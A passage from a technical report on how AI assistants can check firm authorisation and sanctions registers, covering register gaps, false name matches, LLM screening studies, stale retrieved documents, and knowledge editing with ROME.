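Fraudsters can also use the name of a firm that is on the register. When the FCA launched Firm Checker, it advised people to confirm that a firm's contact details match those in the tool. It repeated the advice in November 2026, when it reported that a third of UK adults believed they had seen an investment promotion made with AI in the past year (FCA, 2026). Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise* gives the full advice, which is to check that the firm is authorised for the service on offer and to contact it using the details in Firm Checker. Only 38 per cent of people under 35 said they would check a firm's authorisation before investing, compared with 73 per cent of those over 65.

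An assistant can follow the same advice by giving the user the telephone number from the register instead of one from a web search. This does not stop every fraud. In Financial Reporter's *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to tackle financial fraud*, critics point out that fraudsters often use a registered firm as a decoy and then send the victim to a different business. The first lookup would then be correct, but the assistant would need to do another when the name on the payment request changed.

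### Decisions missing from the register

A register can omit a recent decision. Firms and solicitors can ask for a review of many SRA decisions, including fines and conditions. The SRA's *Publishing regulatory and disciplinary decisions* says the regulator generally waits to publish such a decision until the time for requesting a review has passed and any review has ended. When the SRA closes a firm, it aims to publish promptly because clients need to know. An assistant can therefore trust the register more for a closure than for a recent fine. If it finds no fine, it can tell the user that the SRA has published none, but not that the firm has never had one.

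Registers also lose old decisions. The SRA's general three-year limit, which Blind Justice UK criticised, applies to most decisions from before June 2025. For later decisions about firms, the SRA uses these periods:

| Decision | How long the SRA publishes it |
|---|---|
| Rebuke or fixed penalty | 3 years |
| SRA fine in the two lower bands | 5 years |
| SRA fine in the two higher bands | 10 years |
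| Intervention (the SRA closes the firm) | 5 years |
| Disciplinary suspension | 10 years after it ends |
| Other suspension | Until it ends |
| Revocation, except for dormancy or administrative reasons | Indefinitely, or 10 years after a new authorisation |

The SRA expected to keep about 20 per cent of its roughly 660 annual decisions online for longer than before, according to Legal Futures' *SRA can keep disciplinary decisions online for longer*. These are the serious decisions that a client would most want to know about.

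Harlow and Pike's suspension ended on 1 June 2026. If it was disciplinary, the SRA will publish it until June 2036. If not, the SRA stopped publishing it the day it ended, and a house buyer who checked in December would find an authorised firm with no sign of the suspension. Only a system that had stored the suspension while it was visible could then report it.

News reports and search results can remain available after the official notice is removed. Legal Futures' *SRA disciplinary decisions could stay in public domain for longer* reports the SRA's concern that such information might be incomplete or lack context long after the SRA has removed its own record. An assistant that finds a newspaper story about an old fine but no matching entry should not conclude that the story is false, because the SRA may have published the fine and later taken it down.

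### When a register moves

Until January 2026 the UK government ran two overlapping sanctions lists. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) kept the UK Sanctions List, and the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, kept a Consolidated List of people and organisations whose assets the UK had frozen. OFSI closed its list on 28 January. The FCDO told users to switch to the UK Sanctions List and check that their systems used its new formats and links.

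OFSI's old search tool stayed online, but according to an OFSI notice it searches only designations made up to 28 January 2026. The page is on a government website and the search works normally, but it would return no match for someone the UK sanctioned in February. An assistant with a link to the old tool could therefore clear that person by mistake. The SRA's *UK sanctions screening update* (2026) told law firms to replace their links to the closed list and revise their procedures.

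The two lists differ in scope, so changing the link is not enough. The UK Sanctions List covers all types of sanctions. Its search tool has a filter for people subject to an asset freeze, according to the GFSC, Guernsey's financial regulator. A system that treated every entry on OFSI's list as an asset freeze would be wrong to do the same with the UK Sanctions List. Thomson Reuters' *UK sanctions* reports that the government also kept a separate list of persons subject to certain financial and investment restrictions on Russia. A developer who took "single list" literally could miss it.

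Developers can catch such moves by regularly searching for an entry they know to be recent. If a register stops returning new entries, the system should treat its results as out of date and alert someone.

### When no entry means "no"

An empty search result supports a "no" only if the register covers everyone who holds that status in that territory, the authority keeps it up to date, and the search can find the entry if there is one. If any of these conditions fails, the answer is "unknown".

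| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Firm not on the SRA's register under any of its names | The SRA has not authorised it |
| Firm not among the FCA's warnings | Nothing about whether it is authorised |
| Person not found in OFSI's old search tool | Unknown after 28 January 2026 |
| Company not on OFAC's list | Not listed, but its owners' sanctions may still block it |
| Register unavailable or search failed | Unknown |

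Even a correct negative result applies only to the authority whose register was searched. A conveyancing business missing from the Solicitors Regulation Authority's register may be operating lawfully, because the Council for Licensed Conveyancers may regulate it instead.

Firm Checker also lists firms that the FCA knows are operating without authorisation, so an assistant that treated any match as a good sign would recommend firms the FCA is warning about. The list of warnings can't be complete, since the FCA can only include firms it has discovered.

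The third condition is hardest to satisfy when the user is asking about a person. Firms usually have a number, but for a person the user often has only a name. A search on that name can miss the right entry or find someone else's.

### The harm of a name-only match

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer's credit report from TransUnion carried a warning that his name matched one on OFAC's list. The salesman refused to sell him the car, so his wife had to buy it in her own name. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, so it could not distinguish Ramirez from a sanctioned person with the same names.

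Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such alerts. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that 1,853 of them had suffered a concrete harm and could sue for damages over the alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not passed their alerts on to anyone. The case concerned the right to sue in federal court, not AI, but an assistant that reports a match to a landlord asking about a prospective tenant also passes it on to someone who may act on it.

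### How many matches are false

Most name matches are false because so few people are under sanctions. Let π be the share of customers who are on a list, s the share of listed customers whose names trigger an alert, and f the share of other customers whose names do. The share of alerts that are real is:

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 20 are on a sanctions list. Its search catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, which produces 20 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. An assistant that answered "yes, this person is under sanctions" after each match would be wrong about 99.8 per cent of the time.

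Checking dates of birth removes most of these errors. If customers' birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 22,000 days, then on average fewer than one of the 10,000 wrongly flagged customers would share a full date of birth with the person on the list. But if a bank required an exact match, it would clear some of the people it is supposed to catch, because clerks mistype dates and lists sometimes give only a year.

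### Language models as matchers

Banks mostly handle name variations with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text look, for example by counting the letters that would have to change to turn one into the other. Several recent studies have tested whether language models do better.

The largest public dataset comes from OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and other registers into one database. The dataset, released in *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, each labelled by whether the two records describe the same entity. OpenSanctions' own rule-based matcher had an F1 score of 91.3 per cent, while the best language models scored 98 to 99 per cent. F1 combines precision (the share of claimed matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches found).

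These scores make the rules look better than they are. In 77 per cent of the pairs, the two records do match, so a program that called every pair a match would score 87.0 per cent. A third of the pairs are also secondary records, such as a politician's term of office, that the database had merged automatically and that always match. The error rates for true matches and for different entities are more informative:

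| Method | F1 | True matches missed | Different entities wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 91.3% | 0.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 0.9% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 8.0% | 3% |

The last column is calculated from the counts that Smith and colleagues published. The rules wrongly matched most pairs of different entities, partly because OpenSanctions set them to catch nearly every true match and leave the remaining checks to its analysts. The cases were also difficult because the dataset includes only pairs that already looked alike. In one pair, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have the same name but different identity numbers and fathers. The rules gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

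Even GPT-4o's low error rate would leave a bank with many false alerts. If the same rates applied to the 10,020 alerts in the example above, the model would keep all or nearly all of the 20 real ones and about 390 false ones. About 5 per cent of the alerts it kept would be real.

The instructions that Smith and colleagues gave the models also suit the dataset better than they suit an assistant. They told the models to treat two records as the same entity unless they found a contradiction, such as conflicting dates. If a user supplies only a name, the model has no other details that could contradict the match, so following this instruction would lead it to match Ramirez to the person on OFAC's list. An assistant should instead treat the match as unconfirmed when it has no second identifying detail.

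In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), two Federal Reserve Board staff members, tested models on organisations. They took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from OFAC's lists and used GPT-4o to help write variations of them. For example, "Mellat Ins. Co." should match "Mellat Insurance Company", but "Mellot Insurance Corp." should not. The larger language models produced 92 per cent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy matching method and found 11 per cent more of the true matches.

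The test leaves out much of the difficulty of real screening. All the names came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, and the study excluded people because their names involve too many transliterations. Names and addresses were also judged separately. In practice, "Mellot" could be a different company or a typing error, and only an address or registration number would show which.

Language models were also much slower. The larger ones took an average of three minutes for 400 comparisons, which fuzzy methods completed in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield proposed a cascade that accepts exact matches and fuzzy scores above 98 out of 100, rejects scores below 45, and sends only the rest to a language model. This nearly halved the time without reducing accuracy, although they chose the two limits based on results from the same data. An assistant that compares one name with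 a few candidates can work acceptably at half a second per comparison without the cascade. The cascade would also be unsafe for matching people, because it accepts identical names without further checks, which is the mistake TransUnion made.

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a more cautious arrangement for its own database. One model decides whether two records match, a second looks for reasons that decision might be wrong, and a person reviews the pair if they disagree. In one case, the records of two deputy councillors had nearly identical job titles and a similarity score of 0.97, but the model distinguished them because Schlins and Schruns are different Austrian villages. Models have also wrongly counted plausible career changes against a match, such as a defence minister later becoming prime minister. OpenSanctions gives examples but no error rates for this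 arrangement.

### A test with Turkish spellings

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, examined the next step, deciding which alerts a bank can safely dismiss. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, registered the hypotheses and tests before running the study. The watch list had 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists, and 1,200 of the 12,200 synthetic customers were listed people. Some of the listed people had Turkish spellings of their names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman, and half had small errors in their dates of birth.

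A fuzzy search first produced the alerts. Three open models then compared each customer with the list entry under a written policy. They could dismiss an alert only if the name or date of birth clearly belonged to someone else. Otherwise, they had to escalate it to an investigator. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that dismissed an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

| Method | Listed people dismissed, as registered | Listed people dismissed, after correction | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 |
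|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1.8% | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.9% | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The models reduced the workload because they could tell a different surname from a variant spelling of the same surname. In its registered analysis, the study also found them safe, which it defined as dismissing at most 2 percentage points more listed people than the rule did, after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

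Huyut then noticed that the rule should not have dismissed any listed people, because none was meant to have a conflicting date. The fault was in the program that created the customers. To introduce a small error, it changed one digit of the day of birth. If this gave day 0 or a day after the 28th, it used the 18th instead. For people born at the end of a month, the 18th was a real conflict under the policy, so the rule correctly dismissed these customers, but the test counted them as misses.

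This affected only 21 customers, but without them the rule missed nobody. The models' miss rates were now 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than the rule's, with upper confidence limits of 2.5 to 3.2 points. As a result, none of the models passed the safety test, though the reduction in workload remained.

The models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek treated small differences in dates as conflicts, and Gemma mostly mistook variants of a name for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen assessed both the name and the date correctly but still dismissed the alert. Simple code could catch this error by comparing the model's assessments with its decision. Huyut suggests letting code compare the dates and asking the model only about the names, but did not test this.

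The fuzzy search, which ran before the models, missed more listed people than the models dismissed. It missed 83 of the 1,200, including 31 per cent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names, while the models dismissed between 17 and 24. A second search method, which uses numerical representations of names, found some of these people but still missed 26 per cent of the Turkish spellings. An assistant that searches a sanctions list only for the name as the user typed it has the same weakness, so it should also try other spellings before reporting no match.

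Huyut warns that the alert rates do not represent a real bank, where listed people make up a far smaller share of customers. Huyut tested three models of moderate size with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models might make fewer mistakes.

### A system built on a commercial register

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes an assistant built for the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce (SHAB, its German initials). The gazette publishes notices of company formations, bankruptcies, management changes and liquidations in German, French or Italian. The system converts about seven million records into a graph that links companies and people to the events they took part in.

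When a user asks a question, a language model identifies the type of question, which determines the search tools available. It then calls these tools up to four times, for example to find a company's official number and retrieve its history. If a search fails, the software suggests another way to search. The model writes the answer in a separate call, and the user can inspect the searches and records behind it.

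On 60 questions with answers that Capozzi and Helbing had checked by hand, the system scored 0.83 out of 1 for correctness. The best of the alternatives that searched the notices as ordinary text scored 0.26. Without the repeated searches, the system's score fell to 0.55. GPT-5 graded the answers, and a check of 40 of its judgements found that they agreed fairly well with human ratings.

Some errors came from identifying entities by name. The system once treated a company in liquidation as separate from the same company before liquidation, possibly because Swiss companies add "in Liquidation" to their names. If so, the name stopped matching when the status changed, and linking records by the official company number would have been safer. In another case, the system gave a new branch's address as the company's headquarters because the branch's registration was more recent.

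Capozzi and Helbing could not measure how many records of the same person the system failed to connect, because the gazette gives individuals no official number. They checked that grouped names were spelled alike, but records with the same name can belong to different people. They also tested only one country's register and did not study whether users notice errors when they can inspect the evidence.

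They also did not test how well the system keeps up with changes. It works from a copy of the gazette that ends in September 2025. A Swiss company that went into liquidation in October 2025 would still look active to a user who asked in December 2026.

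## Reading dated sources that disagree

When a register is offline, or the assistant's copy of it ends too early, the assistant has to rely on search results. Suppose a search for Harlow and Pike on 1 December 2026 finds three pages: a 2019 directory page that lists the firm as active, a news page of 1 April 2026 about its suspension, and an SRA notice reinstating it from 1 June. The directory page and the SRA notice both give the right status, but the directory page is right only because the firm has returned to the status it had in 2019.

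### Why searches return old and new pages together

Many retrieval systems convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank texts by how close their embeddings are to the question's. The question "May Harlow and Pike practise?" contains no status, only the firm's name, which is also on all three pages. According to *StaleBench* (2026), the shared name dominates the comparison, so which version comes first is a matter of chance. On real data, the current version came first for 46 per cent of questions, about as often as random selection would put it there. Each further change adds another old version, so a firm that has been suspended and reinstated is harder to get right than one whose status has changed once.

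Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, found the same problem in a search engine that matches words instead of embeddings. They used questions whose answers had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and stored both the current and earlier versions of each article. The first five results included a page with the current answer for 87 per cent of questions and a page with an outdated answer for 88 per cent. When they gave recent pages more weight, the share of questions with an outdated answer in the results fell to 50 per cent, but the share with the current answer also fell, to 70 per cent.

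The model then has to choose between the pages. Ouyang and colleagues told the models today's date, showed them when each passage was last modified, and asked them to give priority to the most current information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters answered 93 per cent of questions correctly. Adding one outdated passage lowered this to between 74 and 88 per cent, depending on the order of the passages:

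| Order of passages | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 81% | 69% | 54% |
| Newest first | 88% | 69% | 41% |
| Oldest first | 74% | 64% | 62% |

Putting the newest passage first helped the largest model but made the Qwen model much worse, so a developer has to test the order on the model in use. These models date from 2024, and the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, which look more like the current page than an old news story would.

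### How an outdated document overturns a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) examined what happens when a model that already knows the current answer reads an outdated document. They collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. A well-known legal reversal came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, which had led courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades.

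The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question without any document.
2. If the answer is correct, the model gets the question again with a short statement of the old recommendation and its year.
3. If the model no longer gives the current answer, the researchers count the answer as poisoned.

The poisoning rate is therefore:

answers that stop being correct after the model reads the old document / answers that were correct without it

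On the medical questions, the old document alone made 30 per cent of previously correct answers wrong for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and 37 per cent for Qwen2.5 (7 billion). When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, the rates rose to 66 per cent for Llama and 75 per cent for Qwen.

A model that switches under that instruction is partly doing what the developer asked, so the lower figures better measure how easily an old page misleads a model by itself. But the instruction is useful when the document is current. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current document with the same instruction, the models corrected 97 to 100 per cent of the medical answers they had previously got wrong, and none of their correct answers became wrong. The instruction makes a model follow the document whether it is current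 or not, so removing it might also lose some of those corrections.

In law, the field closest to licensing, the old document alone made 44 per cent of the Qwen model's correct answers wrong, and 17 per cent of the Llama model's. With the instruction and a label calling the document "most current", those rates rose to 62 and 20 per cent. Across all four fields and four open models, the rates with the instruction ranged from 17 to 91 per cent. The larger models were not consistently better.

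Outdated documents also misled a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without a document, it answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly in every field, but adding one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers and 12 of its 46 correct legal answers.

Asking the model whether a document is out of date does not solve the problem. In a separate test, the small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. The Qwen model labelled 76 of the outdated ones "uncertain". Even when a model had labelled an old recommendation superseded or uncertain, it usually failed to give the current answer when shown that recommendation and told to follow it (36 of 49 cases for Qwen and 35 of 53 for Llama).

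A real web page contains more clues than the short statements in these tests, but some outdated pages contain very few. For *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) wrote test documents that were correct when dated, used the present tense and had no label marking them as old. The April news page about Harlow and Pike is like this. Their method first has the model judge whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. It performed better on average than the methods they compared it with, but the April page would pass that first check because it states the firm's status clearly.

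### Why an end date helps more than a publication date

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models notice when a document becomes outdated. They chose 50 reversals for which an official source showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model saw the old recommendation in two prompts that were identical except for the question date, which was before that point in one and after it in the other. A model should choose the old answer for the earlier date and the current answer for the later one.

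In one version, the prompt gave only the dates of the document and the question. Two others also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. Each result below is the percentage of the time the model chose the old answer while it was valid, minus the percentage afterwards. A perfect model would score 100, and one that ignored the dates would score 0.

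| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With a stated end date, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model made all 50 required switches in both formats. With dates alone, it made 6.

The models may do poorly with dates alone because they lack information, rather than because they reason badly about time. A document from 2015 and a question from 2026 show that eleven years have passed, but not whether anyone changed the recommendation in between. A model that has never learned of the change can't infer it from those dates. The end date supplies the missing fact, so the model only has to compare two dates.

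Ahmed and colleagues' experiments on the internals of the two large models support this. They used activation patching, as Hossain and colleagues did to study stored conflicts, to copy the activations for the earlier question date into the prompt with the later one. This almost completely restored the models' preference for the old answer, whereas doing the same with the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components responsible also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers. The experiment used at most 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model had already responded to the dates as expected.

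A developer can therefore help a large model by giving it the valid time from the status record, such as "suspended from 3 March 2026 until 1 June 2026", instead of a news page and its publication date. The developer should also include the new status. The test offered only two answers, so a model that rejected the old one had to choose the current one, but a suspension can end in reinstatement or revocation, and its end date does not show which.

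### When the date of fetching misleads the model

Web tools often attach another date to a page, the date on which they fetched it. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, tested whether this date affects the answer when the model has both an old and a new version of a page. In one example, the question is which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for. The older version of his Wikipedia page gives the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one the Boston Bruins. The test involves three dates:

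| Date | Meaning | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question date | The day the question is about | 16 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Revision date | When Wikipedia saved this version | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date | When a system fetched this version | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date after the swap | The same two dates, exchanged | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

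The right answer is the Bruins in both cases, because fetching an old version again does not update its text. The question date corresponds to the answer's as-of date, and the collection date corresponds to the observation date in a status record. None of the three dates shows when a status began or ended.

Oh and colleagues made this swap on 595 Wikipedia pages. Five open models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the collection date that matched the question than when the newer version had it. Accuracy for Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters fell from 77 to 28 per cent. The models gave the older answer more often, by a similar margin. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in a repeat on 128 other pages.

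Fetch order alone does not explain the errors. Oh and colleagues set the collection dates on 497 pages to the question date and the day before it, so that the version matching the question date was the one fetched later. Accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points when the older version had the matching date. Remembered facts do not explain the drop either, because the losses exceeded 90 points with invented people and organisations. Swapping the collection dates had little effect when both were months after the question date.

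Telling the models not to choose between versions by collection date hardly helped, and they still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points. Explaining that both pages were archived versions did not help either. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but another model lost 51.8 points even with reasoning.

The two leading commercial models in the study did much better. On the 128 Wikipedia pages, the swap lowered accuracy by about 1 point for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 0.4 to 2.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, depending on the reasoning effort allowed. These differences are small enough to be chance. On the invented records, both models scored 100 per cent at high effort. At low effort, Claude lost 14.1 points, mostly because its answers were longer or mentioned both values. Only one of its 256 answers in the harder condition gave the old value alone.

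GPT-5.5 abandoned most of its correct medical answers while GPT-6 Astra was almost unaffected, but the tests differed as well as the models. GPT-5.5 had only an outdated document to read, whereas GPT-6 Astra had both versions with their revision dates. A strong model can probably choose the newer of two clearly dated versions if the search finds both. For assistants built on such models, finding the current page is probably the harder part.

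An assistant built on a weaker model could easily make the swap. Suppose that on 1 December it opens the April news page about Harlow and Pike, and takes the register entry from a copy refreshed the day before. The outdated page then has a later collection date than the correct entry. A developer can avoid this by keeping collection dates in the database and out of the model's input. If the user needs to know when the assistant last checked, ordinary code can add the date to the finished answer.

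Even correct collection dates may make models less accurate. When Oh and colleagues showed the models the actual day they had fetched both versions, accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower than without a date. The difference was statistically reliable in three of the five models. Part of the drop came from adding the date field at all, since accuracy also fell when the field contained only "unknown".

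### Ranking and filtering by date

A system can also try to remove outdated pages before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a simple re-ranker, which reorders the search results using this score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit wording about replacing earlier guidance

The recency score runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were correct, re-ranking lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in law and medicine for both Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. This modest gain still left rates of 53 to 61 per cent. Without dates, the re-ranker made little difference. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document, so if a directory puts today's date on old listings, re-ranking could be worse than not re-ranking.

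The formula would not help with Harlow and Pike, because it uses only the year. The April news page and the June notice both date from 2026, so they would get the same recency score. Using full dates would put the June notice first, but a November blog post that repeated the news of the suspension would then rank above both. The proof about re-reading old facts applies here too, because a newer page may only repeat an old value.

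Sorting by date can also make final answers worse even when it improves the search results. In *StaleBench*, re-ranking by timestamp raised the share of questions with the current fact ranked first by 46 points, though most of the gain came from facts with only two versions. The outdated facts stayed in the model's input, and one of the two models tested gave worse final answers than it had without re-ranking. A developer who measured only the search results would have missed this decline.

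Filtering works better when the pages are versions of one document. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first identifies which document and version a question is about, then searches only the text of that version. The system also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences, because a change, such as the removal of a clause in 2022, may not be stated in either version.

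VersionRAG was tested on software documentation and on 355 versions of parts of five UK Acts. The legal texts are hard to tell apart. In one schedule of the Localism Act 2011, two versions of about 105 kilobytes each differ in their legal wording in only one paragraph. Across four language models, ordinary retrieval answered 21 to 26 per cent of the legal questions correctly, and VersionRAG answered 68 to 75 per cent. On software documentation, the best result was 94.4 per cent.

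Most of the improvement was possible without the system's more elaborate parts. In a test on software, using one language model, labelling each piece of text with its document and version and then filtering by those labels scored 85.5 per cent. VersionRAG without its stored differences scored 86.1 per cent, which is not meaningfully higher. The stored differences mattered mainly for questions about what had changed and when.

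This suits saved copies of a register, which have a clear order. For a question about 15 April 2026, code could select the last copy from that date or earlier, and comparing copies would show roughly when a status changed. If the only copies of Harlow and Pike's entry were from 1 February and 1 May, the system could report that the suspension began between those dates. Stuhlmann and colleagues found a similar effect when they kept only 26 per cent of their software versions. Their system named the exact version in which a change first appeared for only 20 per cent of questions, but found the correct interval between the remaining versions for 85 per cent. The method can't order other search results, because a news story, a review and a directory page are not versions of one document.

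### Which source to believe

For those pages, a developer needs a rule based on who made the statement. A practical order of precedence for a status fact is:

1. The live register entry, matched by the firm's number.
2. An official notice of the decision from the issuing authority, a court or an official journal.
3. A news report that names the authority and the date of the decision.
4. The model's memory.

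Reviews and undated directory pages can be left out of this order because they are poor evidence of a firm's status. They can still help identify which firm to look up.

The register comes first because it should combine all the authority's decisions, while a notice usually records only one. The SRA's March notice of Harlow and Pike's suspension remains accurate after June, but it contains nothing about the reinstatement. But if an official notice takes effect after the register's last update, the notice should take priority. A court order that suspends a regulator's decision should override the regulator's earlier notice.

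News can also be ahead of the register, for instance while the SRA is waiting to publish a fine. The assistant should then describe the fine as reported but unconfirmed.

Models already tend to rank sources in a similar order. When *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims attributed to different sources, they generally preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But that preference depends on how the prompt labels the source, and an unreliable page can attribute its claim to a regulator. Code should therefore check where each page came from and apply the order before passing anything to the model. In a related test, Oh and colleagues used a program to select the latest version available on the question date and gave the model only that version. On questions about the earlier of two dates, accuracy rose by 15.0 to 30.9 points in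 the five open models.

For Harlow and Pike on 1 December 2026, the sources would support the following:

| Source | Status given | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Live register, seen on 1 December | Active since 1 June 2026 | The firm may practise now |
| SRA notice of March 2026 | Suspended from 3 March | The suspension began on that date |
| News page of 1 April 2026 | Suspended | The firm was suspended on 1 April |
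| Model's memory, cutoff January 2026 | Active | The firm was authorised at some time before the cutoff |

If the register is available, the assistant can answer yes, and the other sources fit into the firm's history. Without the register, the case is harder because the news page ranks above the model's memory, even though the memory happens to be right in December.

The assistant still should not trust its memory over the news, because the April page correctly shows that something changed after the memory was formed. But the page does not show whether the suspension lasted until December. At the invented rates used earlier for such firms, a firm suspended on 1 April has a 48 per cent chance of being active again by 1 December. The assistant should use the order of precedence to decide which source to believe about 1 April, then apply the checking rule to the months since. If it cannot reach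 the register or find a later official notice, the current status is unknown.

Some systems combine authority and age in a single score, so a recent chat message can outrank an official licence record. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives an official database a starting confidence of 0.95 and a chat message 0.30, then halves both every 30 days. A register entry stored on 1 June and never refreshed would fall to about 0.014 by 1 December, before any adjustment for use and feedback, while a chat message from 30 November would still have 0.29. A 30-day half-life might suit office documents, but most licences last for years, so the decay rate should be based on how often that kind of status changes.

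Xu's system settles contradictions by a majority vote among three criteria: which source is newer, which has more authority, and which has had better user feedback. If a November blog post repeated the news of the suspension, it would win on recency and the June register entry would win on authority. User feedback would then determine whether the system treated Harlow and Pike as suspended, although only the SRA can decide that.

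## Changing what the model itself has stored

Retrieval supplies a status for one answer but doesn't change the model's weights, so the next time a search fails, the assistant falls back on what the model learned before January 2026. A developer with access to the weights can instead train a new model from scratch, continue training the existing one on newer text, or alter the particular weights that produce one fact.

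Training a new model moves the cutoff for every fact at once, but Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, call the cost prohibitive for the largest models. Even in a new model, older pages in the training data may outweigh those reporting a recent suspension.

### Continued training on newer text

Continued training repeats the original task, predicting the next word, on text from after the cutoff. The main danger is that the model forgets older material as it learns the new. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a method that kept forgetting close to negligible in models with up to 10 billion parameters. The method raises the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) again and mixes a little of the original text into the new.

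Öncel and colleagues continued training six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages from after their cutoffs, then asked them questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on questions about events after the cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's average on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its earlier score.

These averages combine gains and losses on individual questions. OLMo2-7B, which gained the most, went from wrong to right on 25.3 per cent of true-or-false questions about later events, and from right to wrong on 13.1 per cent. Across all the training settings, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these losses were probably lucky guesses that came out differently the second time, since guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right. But OLMo2-7B also went from right to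 wrong on 6.0 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and from wrong to right on 11.8 per cent. A developer cannot choose which answers change, so a training run that taught the model about Harlow and Pike's suspension could make its answer about another firm wrong.

The training text came from a collection filtered for educational value, which favours pages that teach a topic over commercial or navigational ones. A register entry would probably fail that filter, so a developer would have to add register text deliberately. The recipe also puts continued training before the model learns to follow instructions, so the developer must repeat the instruction stage after each update. Undoing an update is easier, because training a small removable add-on to the weights, a method called LoRA, worked about as well as changing all of them.

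### How ROME changes one fact

Knowledge editing tries to change a chosen fact and nothing else. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They gave it sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the name so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored its original activations one place at a time. At the last token of the name, restoring the feed-forward activations in the middle layers did the most to bring the answer back.

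This part of a layer contains two matrices, or tables of weights. The first helps turn the incoming activations into a list of numbers called a key, k. The second, W, multiplies the key to give another list called the value, Wk. ROME treats W as a store that returns a value for each key.

Suppose that on 3 March 2026 a developer wants a model to say that Harlow and Pike is suspended:

1. The model reads the firm's name after 50 short random texts. The developer averages the keys at the last token of the name to get k, which represents the firm rather than its status.
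2. An optimiser searches for a value v that makes the model complete "The authorisation status of Harlow and Pike is" with "suspended". A penalty keeps its continuation of "Harlow and Pike is a" close to what it was before, so that the firm remains a law firm.
3. The developer replaces W with a new matrix W′ that returns v for k.

The new matrix is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

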